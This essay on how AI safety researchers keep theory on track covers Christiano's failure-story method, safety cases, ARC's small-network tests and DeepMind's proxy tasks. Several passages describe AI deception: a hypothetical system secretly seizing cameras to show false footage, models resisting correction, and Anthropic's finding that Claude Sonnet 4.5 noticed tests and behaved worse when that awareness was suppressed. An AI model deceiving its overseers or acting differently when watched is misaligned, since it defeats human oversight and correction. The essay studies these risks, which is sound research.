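In *My research methodology*, Paul Christiano (2021) describes alternating between thinking of ways to train an AI system and looking for a plausible story in which the resulting system strategically deceives people and resists correction. The story can be unlikely, as long as it doesn't contradict anything he knows about the world. If he finds one, he changes the training method or looks for a new one.

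In his first example, an AI system predicts what cameras would show after each possible plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the system picks the plan with the highest rating. The system might understand the world better than the raters, so it could choose a plan that secretly takes over the cameras and shows pleasant but false footage.

Giving the raters AI assistants that point out consequences they missed would be an improvement, but the raters could still see only the fiction. The system may also have information about things off camera, such as what code a computer is running, that it obtained through a search too complex for the assistants to retrace.

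Christiano's next idea was to search only for models of the world that people can understand. This could fail if the system settled on a model that tracks individual atoms and reads the data directly off them. Adding facts about how atoms relate to the things people care about would complicate the model without improving its predictions. He found a flaw in this scenario, because a computer can't simulate in full detail a world that contains the computer itself. But the scenario still worked if the model used somewhat coarser concepts that were still alien to people, so he went back to improving the method.

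This practice catches elegant solutions that leave out the hard part of the problem. It is also quick, because thinking of one failure story takes less time than finding out how a method behaves in practice. The main drawback is that the standard may be impossible to meet. Christiano put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 percent, and he called feasibility one of his biggest concerns. He might also reject methods that would have worked well enough. Critics say that no real neural network would simulate atoms or reason from axioms. He answers that a method that fails for simple reasoning probably won't work for complicated reasoning.

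The three examples show that a failure story can suggest the next method, but not that the process ever ends. In early 2022 Christiano's organization, ARC, offered prizes for ways to get an AI system to report what it knows. It received 197 proposals, none of which solved the problem. So far the method has been better at eliminating bad ideas than at finding one that survives.

### Working backward from a safety case

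Researchers can also start with the argument that a system is safe, find a step that nobody can support, and turn that step into a mathematical problem.

Suppose a company expects to use a system a billion times and will accept at most a 1 percent chance of any catastrophic failure. The system must fail at most about once in 100 billion uses. If testers run n random tests and see no failure, they can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. They would need 300 billion tests, or 300 for every planned use. To make its safety case, the company needs some way to bound very small probabilities without sampling.

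ARC's work on heuristic arguments starts from this gap. ARC plans to build an estimator that stays accurate under adversarial pressure, and to train a system until its estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably small. Researchers on AI debate similarly derived their open problems from a sketch of a safety case.

Working backward prevents people from proving theorems that no safety argument needs, but they have to agree on the argument, and on the kind of system it covers, before they begin. A new concept that would change the whole argument does not show up as a gap in the old one. Soares defended the opposite approach of noticing what nobody can do even in principle and "tugging on loose threads". He argued that this is common across the sciences and has led to many breakthroughs. The debate sketch has made research easier for outsiders to judge, but its safety case is unfinished, so it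 isn't yet evidence that working backward makes systems safer.

### Testing on small trained networks

Most theories about AI systems make assumptions about trained networks that researchers can often check on a network small enough to examine completely. In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. In practice, ARC judges an explanation of a network by whether someone can use it to calculate how often the network is right, at least as accurately as by running the network on random inputs using the same amount of computing.

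One of the networks has 432 parameters and is right 95.3 percent of the time. Estimating its accuracy by running it on 10,000 random lists typically gives an error of √(0.953 × 0.047 / 10,000), or about 0.2 percentage points. An explanation that uses as much computing has to estimate the accuracy at least as closely.

ARC easily met this standard for a network with 10 parameters, and more or less understands one with 32. For the one with 432, it worked out what 5 of the 16 internal units do, and used the idea to build by hand a larger network that is right 99 percent of the time. But it could not turn this into a good enough estimate for the trained network. Without a definite standard, this partial explanation could easily have been mistaken for success.

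Trained networks also make a better test than random ones. ARC conjectures that every network design has a method that does at least as well as sampling, averaged over random networks of that design. It reports an algorithm for one simple type that often does far better than sampling. But training gives networks a structure that random ones lack, which can make the problem much harder, as the 432-parameter network shows.

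Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, argues that very small models are so unlike the largest ones that researchers may end up studying quirks of the small models. This is a good reason to be cautious about success on a tiny network. Repeated failure is more informative, because someone who can't explain a network with 432 parameters has little reason to expect to explain one with billions. In the abstract of an August 2026 talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described the standard for explaining such small networks as surprisingly difficult to reach. Small networks are also absorbing puzzles, so researchers can get caught up in the test and neglect the larger problem.

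### Time limits and proxy tasks

In December 2025, the same team at Google DeepMind published the most detailed rules for limiting drift. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why the team had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team's work is experimental, but its standard of success had shifted much as it has in some formal research.

The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that split a network's internal activity into many features in the hope that each stands for a recognizable concept. It measured progress by how accurately a small number of features could reproduce the original activity. These scores improved, but they did not measure whether anyone understood the networks better. The team learned more by testing a prediction that classifiers built from such features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and found that they mostly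 did not.

The team now recommends choosing a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help advanced AI go well, and a proxy task that researchers can measure today to track progress towards that goal. Curious researchers may explore without a proxy task for a fixed period, which the team tries to keep to two weeks. They then look for a task that would confirm what they think they have learned, such as predicting the effect of some intervention. If they can't find one, they may extend the period once, and after that they should move on.

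The DeepMind team's favourite example comes from Anthropic, whose tests found no misaligned behaviour in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become better at noticing when it was being tested. Researchers subtracted a pattern associated with tests from its internal activity, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent. The pattern came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The DeepMind team says it is important to check whether the pattern itself contained something that made the model behave badly, but doesn't think that happened here.

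The rules catch nerd-sniping and scores that matter only inside a field, but they can also end work on good ideas that develop slowly. Suppose a good idea has a 10 percent chance of showing its first promising result in any two-week period. With one extension it gets two periods, so its chance of showing a result is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent, and the rule discards about four such ideas out of five. If the chance per period is 40 percent, the rule keeps 64 percent of them. The time limit therefore has to suit the speed of the work, as the team acknowledges for research on new network designs.

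The DeepMind team also describes an exception. In a project led by Christina Lu and mentored by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, researchers studied a model's "Assistant" persona for a month or two without a clear goal before they found a pattern they could use. The DeepMind team thinks the researchers might have found nothing useful if they had begun with a proxy task. It attributes the success of Lindsey's own team at Anthropic partly to good taste and partly to early access to new models, where there is plenty to discover.

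A proxy task can become the goal. A lie detector might score perfectly by catching models that write "I should lie now", yet miss every model that deceives strategically. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the change, warns that the harder people optimize a proxy, the further it is likely to drift from what it should track. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that in practice people end up pursuing the score instead of understanding. The team responds by repeatedly asking how the proxy could diverge from the real goal, and replacing it when it does. Another precaution would be to hold back a second task until the end, as machine-learning researchers do with test data.

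Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, replied that complete understanding remains worth pursuing and has good measures of its own. One, described in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025), is whether an explanation can replace part of a network without making its answers worse. He says every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures, so researchers have to use weaker ones and work up. The replacement test is stronger than the standard DeepMind abandoned because it checks an explanation against the network's behaviour, but it still does not show that the explanation would help anyone make a system safer.

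### Review by outsiders

Outside reviewers notice assumptions that everyone inside a group has stopped questioning, but how useful they are depends on what the organizer asks them. For the 2016 review of MIRI, Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy asked the external academics how new, difficult and significant the results were as research. He also asked the funder's technical advisers how far the results advanced MIRI's own agenda, leaving aside its merits, and how much more results like these would reduce the danger from AI. Asking these questions separately kept a good proof from counting as evidence of safety. It also helped that Soares made his forecasts before seeing the answers.

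Reviewers can miss the point of unfamiliar work. One reviewer wondered why MIRI had not used a standard method that averages experts' predictions, giving more weight to experts who have done well. Soares pointed out that the paper contained an example designed to show why that method fails. When a fair coin in the example comes up heads, the method becomes almost certain that the next outcome will be the same. The reviewer was competent and had read the paper carefully enough to find gaps in a proof, but judged the problem by the standards of a neighbouring field.

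A good precaution is to have reviewers explain in their own words how the formal work is meant to bear on its problem before they criticize that connection. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) does something similar for pragmatic interpretability, describing how the work is supposed to lead to tools that detect hidden goals or prevent misalignment. If an outsider's account differs greatly from the researchers' own, one side has misunderstood the connection, and it is worth finding out which.

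The 2016 review gives mixed evidence. The reviewers found real weaknesses, and the advisers' forecast about deep learning has held up so far, but nobody foresaw how good logical induction would be. Reviews like this take a lot of time, so a small group can't do them often.

### Applied colleagues

Von Neumann thought that a subject far from experience could stay healthy if it was surrounded by related subjects with closer empirical connections. A research organization can do something similar by having theorists work beside people who train and test AI systems. Theorists would then hear about problems they would not have invented, and notice sooner when nobody uses their answers. This addresses Papadimitriou's fear of a field in which theorists mostly talk to one another.

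Christiano wanted theory and applied work to proceed in parallel, even though he preferred to begin with theory. He thought there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that no big theoretical insight would come, in which case only the empirical work would matter. Experiments might also reveal problems nobody had imagined. And even a method that looked good on paper would need far more applied than theoretical effort to work.

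Anthropic's evaluation of Sonnet 4.5 illustrates the benefit of working near a problem. The company's alignment tests had stopped working, and its interpretability researchers were close enough to learn of the problem and had the right tools for it. They were experimenters, so the case is only indirect evidence about theorists.

Contact with applied work can also pull research away from safety. OpenAI's safety researchers had plenty of contact with people building products, and Ngo argues that this led to more useful products but little progress on supervising more capable systems. Von Neumann's condition protects a subject from losing touch with the world, but it does not ensure that researchers remember which question they set out to answer.

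### How much to ask of a young idea

The most serious objection to these practices is that asking for applications too early can kill basic science. Replying to the DeepMind team, Richard Ngo wrote that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all before inventing them. He argued that reasoning about impact within ten years steers people away from important discoveries. Rohin Shah answered that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. The DeepMind team accepted that undirected exploration may produce the most important insights, and wanted part of the field to keep doing it. But it thought too many researchers probably already chose it because they enjoy it.

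*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) uses Galileo as an example of curiosity. In 1609 Galileo demonstrated an improved telescope to the Venetian Senate, which saw the instrument's military value and doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use, and discovered moons around Jupiter. A reader objected that this was hardly idle curiosity, since Galileo had long been interested in whether the Earth moves. Bau agreed and added this context to the essay.

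Galileo had no application in mind, but his question came from outside his instrument. Newton could not have foreseen satellites, but he could say that he wanted to explain the motions of the planets, and astronomers' observations could have shown that he was wrong. It is therefore fair to ask what question a young theory addresses and what would count against it, but unfair to demand an application. If a theory is funded for the sake of AI safety, its funders are also entitled to know how the answer might help.

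While researchers are still looking for the right concepts, the most suitable checks are stories of failure and a written explanation of how the formal work connects to its problem. Both can be done on paper, and the explanation is useful even if it admits a gap in the middle. A strict two-week limit would be a mistake at this stage, because after two weeks logical induction might have looked like two modest, unconnected results. A regular conversation with someone outside the project about whether to continue would do less harm.

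Once the definitions are stable enough to prove theorems about, researchers should test the assumptions on small trained networks and agree on a proxy task, because they then have claims that a test could refute. Outside review is also most useful from this point, when reviewers have results to read and the group hasn't yet built many more papers on them. Working backward from a safety case requires knowing roughly how the system would work, so it suits a later stage or a new project on a familiar kind of system.

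Applied colleagues are useful at every stage, but an organization should hire them early. A group that has spent ten years among theorists will find it hard to recruit engineers and even harder to let them question its assumptions.
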